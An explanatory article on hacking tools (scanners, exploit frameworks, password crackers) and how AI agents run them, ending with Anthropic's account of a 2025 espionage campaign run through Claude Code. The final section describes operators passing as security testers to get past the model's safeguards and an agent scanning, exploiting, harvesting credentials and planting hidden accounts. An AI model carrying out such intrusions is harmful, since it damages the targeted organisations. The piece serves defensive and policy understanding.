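# Password crackers, network scanners and other hacking tools as used by AI agents

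## Hacking tools, AI agents and what makes an attack accessible

Offensive security tools are programs that find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Hired testers use them in penetration tests, which are attacks that a system's owner has permitted to find its weaknesses. Criminals use the same programs without permission. Most of the well-known ones are free to download, and several date from the 1990s.

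AI agents are a more recent kind of user of these tools. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out with a tool and uses the result to choose the next one. With a command line and an internet connection, an agent can find a hacking tool, install it and run it against a target that a person has named. In 2025 and 2026, companies and researchers described cases in which agents did this against real systems. Many of those accounts come from firms that sell AI models or security services, so it matters who made each claim and how much of it others could check. The main question is how much an agent helps a person carry out an attack they could not have managed alone. Answering it requires knowing what the tools do, how a model operates them, and what kept most people from breaking into computers before agents existed.

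### The tools and their makers

A network scanner finds which machines respond on a network and which services they run. A service is a program that waits for connections, such as a web server. Nmap is the best-known scanner. Gordon Lyon, a programmer who also goes by the name Fyodor, published it in September 1997 in the hacker magazine *Phrack*. It was about 2,000 lines of code and ran only on Linux. Lyon wrote it for himself because he wanted one free tool to replace many special-purpose scanners, and he hoped others would find it useful. According to the history on the Nmap project's site, he gave the first release no version number because he didn't plan another, but he published a second four days later.

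Vulnerability scanners compare what they find on each machine with a list of known flaws, and report only that a flaw may be present. Renaud Deraison was already writing an early one, Nessus, when he asked Lyon in March 1998 whether he could use some of Nmap's code. Nine days later he sent Lyon a pre-release version of Nessus. Nuclei, a more recent open-source scanner from the company ProjectDiscovery, uses short templates that its users write and share, each describing how to check for one flaw.

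Burp Suite, made by the British company PortSwigger, sits between a tester's browser and a website and lets the tester read and alter each request before it reaches the site. PortSwigger gives away a basic edition and sells a fuller one. The open-source program sqlmap automatically searches for SQL injection, a flaw in which a website passes a visitor's input to its database as though it were part of a command.

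An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that uses a flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow. Exploit frameworks collect exploits and let the user run them through one interface. HD Moore created the most famous framework, Metasploit, in 2003. It held about 900 exploit modules by the time he spoke to GCN (2012), a magazine for American government technology staff. The user picks a target, a module and a payload (the code that will run on the target if the exploit works), then launches the exploit.

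Password crackers recover passwords by guessing. A system normally stores a password as a hash, a scrambled form that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The cracker hashes each guess and compares the result with a stolen hash. John the Ripper, a free cracker from the Openwall project, dates from 1996. Jens Steube started Hashcat, which is also free and is known for its speed on graphics cards.

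Kali Linux bundles most of these tools into one download. It is a version of the Linux operating system with several hundred security tools, and its developers offer it to hobbyists as well as professionals. OffSec, a company that trains penetration testers, maintains it and promises in the *Kali Press Release* that it will always be free.

Moore gave Metasploit away for openly political reasons. He told GCN that criminals already had exploits and attack tools while the people defending systems had few, and he wanted both on the same footing. When the security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit in 2009, Moore said in Rapid7's *Metasploit Rising* (2009) that the company had committed itself to keeping the project open source. Rapid7 sells more convenient editions built on the free core. Moore later said in Help Net Security's *Past, present and future of Metasploit* that Rapid7's backing had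 made the software far more acceptable inside companies. Nmap is also both an open-source project and a successfully funded business, according to Farrow's *Interview with Gordon Lyon*. Lyon left his job in 2002 to work on it full time, and Google paid students to improve it from 2005.

Defenders need these programs to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a handbook for the American standards agency NIST, recommends scanners for finding machines and services that should not be there, and password crackers for finding accounts with weak passwords. A penetration test then shows which weaknesses an intruder could really use, and whether anyone would notice. Defenders sometimes need a tool urgently, as in March 2009, when the Conficker worm had infected millions of machines and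 Lyon released a special version of Nmap that could detect it from across a network. So many people downloaded it that his hosting company dropped the site for using too much bandwidth.

Moore drew a lot of criticism early on for making attacks easy. He replied that attackers already had tools. "The bad guys don't use Metasploit," he told GCN, and added that almost every exploit in the collection had first appeared in real attacks. GCN printed the first claim without testing it. The second may well be true, but it proves less than Moore wanted, because an exploit that one gang has used is still new to everybody else. The same article gives an example. In August 2012, attacks came to light that used a zero-day in Java, a flaw with no fix because the software's makers had not known about it. Metasploit's developers built their own exploit before Oracle, which owns Java, issued a fix. That let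 them check the fix when it arrived, but it also put the attack in a free collection, where people who could never have written it could use it.

### The stages of an intrusion

Breaking into an organisation takes several steps, and different tools serve different steps. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government, keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK. As of August 2026, the catalogue grouped these methods under 15 aims, from gathering information to damaging the victim's systems, but five stages are enough for most purposes.

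| Stage | What the intruder is after | Tools that help |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Which machines exist, what they run, where they might be weak | Nmap, Nuclei |
| First access | A way in: a flaw in an exposed service or website, or a working password | Metasploit, Burp Suite, sqlmap |
| Wider privileges | An administrator's rights in place of an ordinary user's | Metasploit, Hashcat, John the Ripper |
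| Movement between machines | Other systems on the same internal network | Nmap from the inside, Metasploit, stolen credentials |
| Theft | The data worth having, and a way to copy it out | sqlmap for databases; otherwise ordinary file-transfer programs |

A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is asking for access, and intruders collect credentials at every stage after the first. They tend to use password crackers late, because they can usually copy stored hashes only from a machine they already control. They can also trick an employee into giving up a password without using a hacking tool. Some of the other aims MITRE lists, such as hiding from defenders or keeping a foothold after a restart, depend more on technique than on any program in the table.

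Real intrusions also return to earlier steps. Scarfone and colleagues describe penetration testing as a loop between discovery and attack. An exploit often gives less access than the tester hoped for, or only reveals something new about the network, and the tester goes back to scanning with better information. Most tests look for combinations of flaws that give more access than any single flaw would. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as a search, first broad and then deep, in which testers keep deciding which path to follow and when to abandon one. The programs in the table do not make those decisions. Until recently a person had to make them, and an agent now takes over that part of the job.

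### How an agent uses a tool

A language model on its own produces only text. The harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act, turns some of that text into action. The operator, who gives the agent its target and goal, types a request, and the harness sends it to the model with a list of the available tools. The model outputs a proposed action in a form the harness can recognise, such as a scan of a certain machine. The harness runs the scan, adds the results to the session record and sends the record back to the model, which uses it to propose the next action. This repeats until the model outputs a message that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit on steps or spending.

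Command-line tools suit AI agents very well because they take typed commands and print text, and a model can write the commands and read the output. Some of these tools were designed decades ago, and Nmap, for example, did not have to be rewritten for agents.

In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) review 100 peer-reviewed papers on such agents and describe the same cycle of observing, reasoning and acting. They write that memory plays a large part in this cycle because, over a long session, an agent needs a record of what it has scanned, which ideas failed and what evidence supports a finding. They conclude that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents whose authority is firmly limited or whose behaviour others can audit.

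A model can be connected to a tool in several ways, and the most common standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Without a standard, developers have to write a separate connection for every pairing of an AI application with a tool. With MCP, a small program called the server lists the tool's functions in a fixed format, with a plain-language description of each and the inputs it takes. A matching part of the AI application, called the client, shows this list to the model, carries the model's requests to the server and brings back the results. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) reported more than 10,000 active public MCP servers and listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that had adopted the protocol. In the same announcement, Anthropic handed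 MCP to a new body under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects. Nearly all MCP servers have uses unrelated to hacking, such as connecting models to calendars, code and company databases.

Hacking tools can be connected in the same way, though. Kali Linux's *Kali & LLM* (2026), a guide its developers published in January 2026, explains how to run Kali's tools from Anthropic's ordinary desktop application. The connecting program, Kali Linux's *mcp-kali-server*, is 56 kilobytes. For their demonstration, the developers typed one English sentence asking Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to scan a machine that the Nmap project leaves open for practice. The application asked the user for permission. The server's log then shows a check for four tools and a single 14-second scan, after which the model summarised the result. The developers point out that they paid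 nothing. The demonstration proves little about attacks, since an Nmap scan of one practice machine is about the easiest task in hacking, and the user had already set up both computers and installed the missing tools. It does show that the operator need not know how to write an Nmap command.

MCP makes hacking tools more convenient for agents to use, but agents don't need it. Deng and colleagues tabulate eight research systems for automated penetration testing, and seven of them simply gave the model a command line. A rule that kept hacking tools out of MCP would therefore do little to keep them from agents.

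Access to the internet matters much more. It lets an agent download tools it lacks and look up the documentation when it uses one incorrectly. Deng and colleagues found that adding missing manuals and usage instructions to one system, PentestGPT, raised the share of 104 web-hacking exercises it completed from 27% to 38%. Published exploits are online too. Scarfone and colleagues noted in 2008 that some public databases of flaws included instructions or code for exploiting them. Internet access also lets an agent reach far more targets. In 2010 the Nmap developers scanned the million most popular websites and made a mosaic of their icons. An agent in a sealed laboratory network can attack only the machines its owners have put there, while one with an open connection can at least try to connect to almost any machine online.

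### The four barriers

An attacker needs tools, the skill to use them, time, and money for running costs. Free software had already lowered some of these barriers much more than others before AI agents began using hacking tools.

Obtaining hacking tools is hardly a barrier any more. In Rapid7's *25 Years of Nmap* (2022), a security professional recalls that Nmap, Nessus and the password cracker L0phtCrack all appeared within about a year in the late 1990s and opened the field to beginners like him. L0phtCrack was a commercial product, and the full edition of Burp Suite still costs money, but free programs now cover every stage of an intrusion. However, no free collection contains an exploit for an unpublished flaw.

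Free tools lowered the skill barrier but did not remove it. "Script kiddies", as the security trade disparagingly calls them, attack systems with programs that they did not write and do not understand. Metasploit's modules let them use exploits that took an expert to write, but they get stuck when a program prints something unexpected, or when a module fails and they have to work out why. Lyon concedes that Nmap's hundred-odd options can confuse novices, and the book he wrote to explain them took nearly four years. Kali's developers tailor their system to experienced testers and write its documentation for readers who already know Linux. Even for a scan of ports and services, Scarfone and colleagues expect a tester to know networking in general and the protocols of several operating systems, and to be able to interpret the output.

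The same handbook calls penetration testing "labor-intensive" and says that it "requires great expertise". The expertise is needed to minimise the risk to the systems under test, which a clumsy attack can crash. An intruder may not care about that risk, though a crashed server does tend to attract attention, and so can get by with somewhat less skill than the professional standard suggests.

Both are labor-intensive. Scanners automated the most tedious work long ago, and one 2011 release of Nmap cut certain scans from hours to minutes. But vulnerability scanners raise many false alarms, as Scarfone and colleagues warn, and somebody has to check them. Searching by hand can turn up new or obscure flaws that a scanner misses, but it is far slower. Somebody also has to decide what to do next at each step. This work takes skill, and skilled people are scarce. Deng and colleagues cite an estimate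 by ISC2, a professional association, that the world is short of 4.7 million cybersecurity workers. For criminals, the shortage meant that one competent person could work on only a few victims at a time.

Running costs seldom stopped human attackers, who needed a computer and an internet connection. Cracking strong passwords is the exception, because trying every possible combination can take serious computing power and months or years. Using an agent raises an attacker's running costs, at least at first. Commercial providers charge for the text a model reads and writes, and each pass through the agent's loop gives the model more to read. Attackers who run their own models have to pay for the hardware.

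Agents therefore add little in the way of tools, and they cost money to run. If they widen access to attacks, they must do it by supplying skill and time. Deng and colleagues offer some early evidence on where the difficulty lies, from 200 failed attempts by five systems. In 42% of them, the agent lacked a tool or the knowledge to use one, which better equipment could fix. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but used it badly: it forgot a password it had found earlier, spent too long on one approach, or kept scanning and never attacked. Script kiddies are known for similar failures. The finding is dated, however, because the systems ran on models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5, and stronger ones have appeared since. The researchers also built an agent that estimates how hard each path is before committing to it. With Claude Opus 4.5, it completed up to 91% of the 104 web exercises and took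 over four of the five machines in a simulated company network. As the researchers note, such exercises are easier than real attacks because someone has designed them to be solvable.

Unlike Nmap, which runs for anyone who starts it, an agent depends on a model that may refuse to do the work. The company that runs the model can also monitor how customers use it and close their accounts. An operator can try to persuade a commercial model that the work is legitimate, find a model whose developer is less strict, or use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. This last option has become ordinary. When Kali Linux's developers continued their series in 2026, they ran the whole setup offline, with the model on their own hardware. How much an operator gives up by using an open-weight model depends on how far such models lag behind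 commercial ones at hacking, and on the price of a machine that can run them.

The four barriers and this condition can be used to judge a particular case, but the operator's starting skill is hard to establish. A server's log may record every program that ran and when, but it will not show whether the operator could have done the same work unaided in a week or could not have done it at all.

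## How network scanners and password crackers work, and what an agent changes

Network scanners and password crackers do simple work very fast. An agent can decide which machines to examine more closely and which guesses to try first. It cannot speed up a network connection or weaken a good password, so its value depends on how much of the work requires judgement.

### Addresses, ports and replies

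A machine that anyone can reach over the internet has a numerical address. IPv4, the older and still common address system, uses 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. One machine can run many services at a single address, so each service listens on a numbered port between 0 and 65,535. Websites conventionally use port 80, or port 443 for encrypted connections. SSH, a service for logging in to a machine remotely, uses port 22.

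To test a port, a scanner sends the same short message that any computer sends to open a connection. *ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013), the paper that introduced the scanner of that name, describes the possible results. If a service is listening, the machine replies that it is ready to connect. If the port is closed, the machine sends a refusal, which reveals that a machine is there. Usually nothing comes back. In a sample of about two million addresses, fewer than 2% had port 80 open, and that was the most common open port. When there is no reply, there may be no machine at the address, a firewall (a filter that blocks unwanted traffic) may have discarded the message, or the message may have got lost.

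An open port doesn't prove much either. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) reviews research showing that equipment in the middle of a network often answers for services that do not exist. Port numbers are also a poor guide to what is running, since only 3% of web services were found on port 80 and only 6% of services using the standard encryption protocol were on port 443. To identify a service, a scanner has to complete the connection and exchange a few messages in the expected protocol. Many services then give their name and version number. Nmap can do this itself. For larger surveys, the ZMap Project offers a companion program, ZGrab, which handles a dozen protocols, including those of web and mail servers and some industrial control equipment.

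A vulnerability scanner can use a service's name and version to look up which published flaws affect it. The match may be wrong, because some vendors fix a flaw without changing the version number that the service reports. A better check sends a harmless request that vulnerable and patched versions respond to differently, but someone has to write that check for each flaw.

### Scanning the whole internet

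A scanner that sends a million probes a second needs about 72 minutes to check one port on each of the 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, with one probe per address.

Scan times on real equipment are close to this 72-minute estimate. In 2013, Durumeric and colleagues scanned every public IPv4 address in about 44 minutes with an entry-level server and an ordinary office connection at their university. Their scan was faster than the estimate because their server could send 1.4 million probes a second and ZMap skips blocks of addresses reserved for other purposes. They estimated 70 minutes for a slower network card. The ZMap Project now lists a scan time of five minutes for a connection ten times as fast.

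Earlier surveys had taken far longer. Durumeric and colleagues cite two that used Nmap, one from 2010 that took three months on three computers and another from 2011 that took 25 hours on 25 rented machines. The ZMap team timed ZMap and Nmap on a million random addresses and calculated that Nmap, even when adjusted for speed, would need 62 days to send one probe to every address on the internet.

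Nmap is slower because it keeps a record of every probe, waits for the reply, and adjusts its pace to avoid overloading a network. This suits a close look at a few machines. ZMap keeps no such record and uses simple number theory to visit every address exactly once. For example, if you start from 1 and repeatedly multiply by 3, keeping only the remainder after dividing by the prime number 7, you get 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again, which covers every number from 1 to 6 once. ZMap does the same with 4,294,967,311, the smallest prime above 2^32. It needs to store only the multiplier, the starting point and the current address. The scrambled order also spreads out the probes so that they don't flood any single network. To recognise genuine replies, ZMap computes a code from each target's address and a secret key, and puts it in parts of the probe that affect the reply.

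A scan this fast misses a small share of machines. The team estimated that one probe per address finds 98% of the machines that are listening, and later researchers measured a loss of 2.7% for web servers. The number of ports limits a scan much more. At a million probes a second, testing all 65,536 ports on every address would take almost nine years, so even someone with a fast scanner has to choose what to look for.

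Scanning for a single protocol can reveal millions of vulnerable devices within hours. On 29 January 2013 HD Moore, the creator of Metasploit, published flaws in software for UPnP, a protocol that lets devices on a home network find each other. Thirteen days later Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet for devices using UPnP in under two hours. Of the 15.7 million that answered, about 3.4 million ran versions with the flaws, and an attacker could have taken over each of these with a single message. Writing the probe took the researchers about four hours and 150 lines of code. They only counted the devices, but they pointed out that an attacker with a similar program could have infected all the vulnerable ones within hours of Moore's announcement, long before most owners could install a fix.

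High-speed scanning can also find machines whose addresses are secret, so secrecy gives them less protection. The same researchers looked for Tor bridges, entry points to the anonymity network Tor that its developers leave off public lists so that censors cannot block them. They found between 79% and 86% of the bridges then in use.

Internet-wide scanning is now routine. In the first three months of 2024, ZMap produced 35% of the packets in internet-wide scans of the most common type, according to Durumeric and colleagues. Most of the ZMap traffic came from security companies and cloud providers, and none of the hundred networks that sent the most belonged to a university. The largest source was Google's cloud service, where the security company Palo Alto Networks runs a product that shows customers which of their machines are exposed. Attackers use ZMap too. Between 2021 and 2023, the developers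 of two families of malware that spreads among household devices built it into their programs. Durumeric and colleagues say it is difficult to tell from the traffic alone what a scan is for, so a company that detects one can't conclude that an attack has begun.

An attacker may not need to scan, because Shodan and Censys maintain public indexes of machines exposed to the internet. Both services scan continually, and Censys collects some of its data with ZMap. Users can search for every machine running a particular version of a program, for example. Searching an index sends nothing to the machines listed, so their owners see no sign of it. Entries do go out of date, and a careful intruder would check a target again before relying on them. Several countries, including Britain, use similar data to warn organisations about exposed systems.

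### What an agent changes about scanning

An agent can help plan a scan and interpret the results. It can work out which ports a certain product uses, choose between an index and a fresh scan, and turn a plain English request into a suitable command, as it did in the demonstration by Kali Linux's developers. Detailed results for one company's network can run to thousands of lines, most of them unimportant. A novice may miss a server running an old version with a well-known flaw, but a model has a fair chance of noticing it because its training text includes manuals, flaw descriptions and security write-ups.

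Internet-wide scans return more results than a model can read at once. In May 2013, ZMap found 34.5 million addresses with port 443 open. An agent has to sort a list that long with ordinary programs, which it can write as it goes. It could probably also write a special probe like the UPnP one in less than four hours, but the hardest part was finding the flaws, which Moore had already published.

An agent doesn't change how many probes a connection can carry or how machines reply to them. If a firewall discards the probe or the owner has installed the fix, the agent gets no reply or a useless one, as anyone else would. Defenders can also detect its scans. Feng and Sakurai (2025) explain in *Network Intrusion Detection* that most detection systems still compare traffic with a list of known patterns. An agent that runs a standard scanner produces the same patterns as a person who runs it. According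 to the survey, these systems miss attacks that match nothing on the list, and they struggle to connect the stages of an intrusion because each stage can look harmless on its own. An agent or a skilled person could exploit both weaknesses.

In early tests by Deng and colleagues, some agents kept scanning and never attacked because they lacked judgement, and a faster scanner would not have fixed that. An intruder has since used AI tools in real attacks, the FortiGate break-ins of early 2026, which involved a scan for weakly protected firewalls.

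### How a password cracker works

When someone logs in, the system hashes the password they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who has copied the stored hashes can do the same on his own computer, hashing guesses until one matches, without ever reversing a hash.

If two people choose the same password, a simple system stores the same hash for both. The thief can then hash a guess once and compare it with every account in the file, or look up the stolen hashes in a precomputed table. A salt prevents both shortcuts. It is a random value that the system mixes into each password before hashing and stores next to the hash. The salt isn't secret, but because each account has a different one, the thief has to hash every guess separately for each account and can't rely on a table made in advance. A salt does little to protect a single targeted account, which takes the same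 number of guesses with or without it.

The choice of hash function affects how quickly a thief can guess passwords from stolen hashes. General-purpose functions such as MD5 and SHA-256 are designed to be fast. Functions made for passwords, such as bcrypt and Argon2, are deliberately slow, and an administrator can make them slower as computers improve. A user who logs in once will not notice a delay of a fraction of a second, but it slows every guess the thief makes.

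Argon2 also uses a lot of memory, which limits how many guesses a graphics card can process at once. In the talk *Password cracking*, Solar Designer (2024), a developer from the project behind John the Ripper, gives the example of a gaming card released in 2016. Each guess took 16 megabytes, so the card could handle only 480 at once and tested about 1,700 a second. By comparison, a PDP-11/70, a minicomputer of the mid-1970s, could test about 800 Unix passwords a second. He concludes that for well-protected passwords, the speed per device has not obviously changed much in half a century.

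NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of its 2025 password standard, calls for both salts and a slow function. It also recommends a further step using a secret key stored separately from the hashes, ideally in protected hardware. A thief who takes the hashes without the key cannot usefully test guesses. The standard cannot protect old systems that still use fast functions, or hashes that criminals have already stolen.

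Crackers seldom try every combination in order, because people choose predictable passwords. Early cracking programs tried words from dictionaries. In 2009, a breach at RockYou exposed 32.6 million passwords that the company had stored without hashing, which gave crackers a better source of guesses. Solar Designer explains that earlier collections contained mostly passwords that somebody had managed to crack, whereas the RockYou list showed what people really chose. John the Ripper's current list has about 1.8 million entries, selected from the RockYou passwords and later leaks.

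The cracker then applies rules that vary each word as a user might, such as by capitalising the first letter or adding a digit at the end. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* gives the example of someone who wants to use "password" and is likely to choose "Password1" if told to include a capital letter and a number, or "Password1!" if a symbol is also required. For this reason, NIST no longer allows such requirements. It asks for at least 15 characters when a password is the only protection, and for passwords to be checked against a list of common or leaked ones.

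### How long cracking takes

A password of eight random lower-case letters has 26^8, or about 2.1 × 10^11, possibilities. A cracker can try them all in about two seconds at 10^11 guesses a second, or in about 24 days at 10^5 guesses a second. On average, it will find the password in half that time.

Longer passwords take far longer to crack by brute force. There are about 4.8 × 10^23 possible passwords of twelve random characters drawn from the 94 letters, digits and symbols on an English keyboard. Trying them all would take about 150,000 years, even at the faster rate.

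Both rates are realistic for current hardware, though the slower one needs explanation. Specops' *Do AI GPUs Make Password Cracking Faster?* (2026) gives Hashcat's benchmark results for Nvidia's RTX 5090, an expensive gaming card. Specops sells password-security software, so it has an interest in alarming figures, but anyone with the card can repeat the test. The times in the table are calculated from these rates by division and assume random passwords of the two kinds above.

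| Hash function | Guesses a second on one RTX 5090 | All eight-letter passwords | All twelve-character passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 219.5 billion | 1 second | 69,000 years |
| NTLM, used by Windows | 340.1 billion | 0.6 seconds | 44,000 years |
| SHA-256 | 27.7 billion | 8 seconds | 540,000 years |
| bcrypt, benchmark setting | 304,800 | 8 days | 50 billion years |
| bcrypt, a more realistic setting | about 9,900 | 8 months | 1.5 trillion years |

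The benchmark for bcrypt is misleading because it uses a very low work factor. Solar Designer says guessing is 8 to 128 times slower against real systems. The last row comes from *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds* (maxdha, 2025), a post on Hashcat's forum by a user who asked why his two cards were each making fewer than 10,000 guesses a second when he had expected 294,000. One anonymous post is weak evidence, but his hash took 32 times as much computation as the benchmark's, and 294,000 divided by 32 is about 9,200, close to the speed he saw.

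At that setting, 10^5 guesses a second takes about ten cards, which a criminal could rent. SecurityBrief Asia reports that owners of machines with 8 to 16 of these cards sometimes rent them out for around $5 an hour. If that price covers a whole machine, the 24-day search would cost about $2,900, which an attacker might plausibly spend on a valuable account but not on an ordinary one. IBM's *The ‘Cracken’ in action* reports that the company's penetration testers were spending $2,500 to $3,000 a month on rented machines before they built their own. The testers had only three or four days to crack a password before a project ended, but a real attacker can take longer.

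Adding hardware speeds up a search only in proportion to the amount added, so it can't make a search that would take tens of thousands of years practical. In a test that Solar Designer cites, eight cards of the previous generation together made two trillion guesses a second against NTLM. At that rate, the twelve-character search would still take more than 7,000 years.

The boom in AI hardware has changed password cracking little. In the Specops comparison, two chips that companies buy to train and run AI models, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI300X, were slower than the gaming card on every hash function, although such chips cost about $30,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* explains that cracking depends on arithmetic with 32-bit whole numbers, while makers of AI chips devote most of the space to the less precise arithmetic that models use. AMD's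 chip should have been the fastest at whole-number arithmetic, and the article attributes its slower result to Hashcat's code, which suits Nvidia's products better. Better code could therefore narrow that gap, but a modest gain in speed would not change any of the conclusions in the table.

These calculations leave out passwords that people make up themselves. Gadget Review's *Gaming GPUs Can Crack Your Passwords In Minutes* reports a study of 231 million leaked passwords by the security company Kaspersky. If a system had stored them with MD5, an RTX 5090 would crack 48% of them within a minute and 60% within an hour. Slow hashing doesn't fully protect such passwords. At 9,900 guesses a second, a single card can make 855 million guesses in a day, enough to try every entry on John the Ripper's list in more than 400 variations, very likely including "Password1!".

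### Guessing at a login page

All these speeds apply only if the attacker has already stolen the hashes. Without them, the attacker has to submit guesses to the login page and wait for each response. The defender's server limits how fast the attacker can guess, and it can stop responding.

NIST requires organisations to limit failed login attempts on each account. The software vendor Optro says the cap is 100 in a row and that most organisations set a much lower limit. An attacker with 100 guesses at a password of eight random letters has about one chance in two billion of getting it right. A password that can be cracked in a second or two from a stolen MD5 hash is therefore quite safe at a login page that limits attempts.

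An attacker can get around a limit on guesses per account by trying one or two very common passwords on thousands of accounts. Lists of forbidden passwords partly address this. NIST wants these lists to be long enough to block the passwords an attacker would probably try before reaching the limit, and sees little benefit in much longer lists.

A second factor, such as a code from a phone, protects an account even when an attacker guesses the password. Neither measure stops a thief from cracking password hashes that have already been copied. A cracked password can still be useful to the thief, because it may also open another account that has no second factor.

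### What an agent changes about cracking passwords

Solar Designer describes password cracking as "simple on the surface", with a low barrier to entry, but serious computer science underneath. The best results come from using several methods in sequence, adjusting each one based on what the previous one found. For example, if many of the first hundred passwords recovered from a company combine the name of a local football club with a year, the next round should start with football clubs and years. Good crackers also add recovered passwords to their word lists.

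An agent can take over much of this work, including identifying the type of hash, selecting word lists and rules, gathering names and dates connected with the target, and revising the plan after each round. Its help should matter most when guessing is slow. At 200 billion guesses a second, a poor choice of word list barely delays the attacker, but at a few thousand a second, the order of the guesses largely determines whether he finds the password within a week or not at all. With an agent, someone who would previously have given up could therefore crack some badly chosen passwords, even those protected by a slow hash function. This is an inference from how the tools work, because Deng and colleagues scored their agents on whole exercises and did not show how much a model improves a cracking run.

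In an older line of research, neural networks generate the password guesses themselves. Solar Designer reviews several attempts, beginning with a 2016 network that outperformed other methods of generating guesses. It was apparently so slow that its creators only simulated its performance beyond ten million guesses, which a modern graphics card can test against MD5 in less than a thousandth of a second. About half of the first billion guesses from a later family of networks were duplicates. Researchers have since reduced these problems, but a model that produces guesses one at a time is still poorly suited to fast hashes, where a simple rule can generate guesses with very little computation.

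In a talk in May 2024, he listed a language model "guiding the user" among possible future features of cracking software. Less than two years later, Kali's developers were publishing instructions for connecting a model to their tools. Their demonstration used a scanner, but an agent with a command line can operate a cracker in the same way. The model plans and reads the results, while John the Ripper or Hashcat does the guessing at its usual speed.

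An agent may save the most time by avoiding cracking. Intruders often find passwords in plain text, in a configuration file or an old message, and can then try them on other machines they can reach. This work is repetitive and requires some record-keeping. Agents don't get bored by repetition, and a harness that keeps a list of credentials largely fixes the forgetfulness that Deng and colleagues saw in early agents.

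A password of twelve random characters is as impractical for an agent to crack as for a person with the same graphics cards, and someone has to pay for the cards in either case. An agent that guesses passwords at a login page also faces the same limits on guesses and the same request for a second factor. In one recorded case, a run of 30,000 login guesses failed.

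## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that a group was using Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks. Claude Code is a harness that lets Anthropic's model Claude write and run programs. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and described the campaign that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, described this as probably the first public case of a state using AI this way in attacks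 that succeeded.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, testified under oath in December 2025 that most of the attempted break-ins failed and that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm. Over the next ten days, the company closed the group's accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. His testimony is in the congressional hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

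### Who did what

The operators built their own harness around Claude Code, entered their targets into it, and posed as security testers doing defensive work. The harness gave separate copies of the model narrow tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and pursued several targets at once. Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases.

| Phase | The agent's part | The operators' part |
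|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and started the run |
| Reconnaissance | Scanned several targets in parallel, catalogued hundreds of services, picked out valuable systems such as databases | Read the results and decided what to do next |
| Finding and testing flaws | Looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits and tested them | Approved the attack itself |
| Credentials and movement | Collected credentials, tried them on internal systems, recorded which ones worked where | Reviewed the credentials and approved access to sensitive systems |
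| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Wrote up services, credentials and stolen data throughout | Apparently passed lasting access to other teams |

Anthropic gives times for two examples. In a break-in, the agent took one to four hours to scan the target, find a flaw, write and test an exploit, get in and look around. The operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. In a database theft, the agent worked for two to six hours. It logged in with stolen credentials, copied password hashes, identified the most powerful accounts, created a hidden account for later use, and downloaded and sorted the data. The operator then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

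If the operator's short times are matched with the AI's short times, and long with long, the operator supplied about 3 to 5% of the hours in these examples. That is well below the 10 to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people across the campaign. Choosing targets and checking results probably account for some of the difference, but Anthropic gives no times for them. It also doesn't define a unit of tactical work or say whether its estimate includes the hours spent building the harness. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests to the model, so the 80 to 90% it attributes to the AI is a rough measure of activity.

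In a blog post summarising the report, Anthropic first claimed that the model had made thousands of requests per second. A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the lower rate is too fast for a person typing each request, and Anthropic treats the pace as proof that the model worked autonomously. However, an ordinary program can send requests just as quickly. Anthropic says the harness tracked the attack's progress, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results. Some of the apparent autonomy therefore came from conventional software around the model.

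Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. If he is even roughly right, the group saved a lot of skilled labour.

### Free tools and a custom harness

The group relied mostly on open-source network scanners, database exploitation frameworks, password crackers and binary analysis suites (programs for examining compiled software without its source code). Anthropic doesn't name the products, or describe any password that the group recovered with a cracker. The credentials it describes came from internal services and configuration files, where an agent can find them without cracking anything.

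Anthropic says the group's custom development went into integrating tools. The group used small Model Context Protocol servers to connect Claude to several kinds of tool. One server ran commands on machines dedicated to penetration testing. Others operated a web browser, analysed code, checked suspected flaws systematically and confirmed that exploits had worked. The free scanners and crackers already did their jobs well, so the group had little to gain from writing better ones. It needed a way for the model to run several tools at once, a record that let an attack resume days later, and points where the work stopped for a person's approval.

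Some of this integration may have been fairly easy. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, ready-made programs that connect a model to penetration-testing tools were already easy to find. CyberScoop reports that researchers at New York University built a similar harness earlier in 2025 with a publicly available version of ChatGPT and automated large parts of a ransomware attack.

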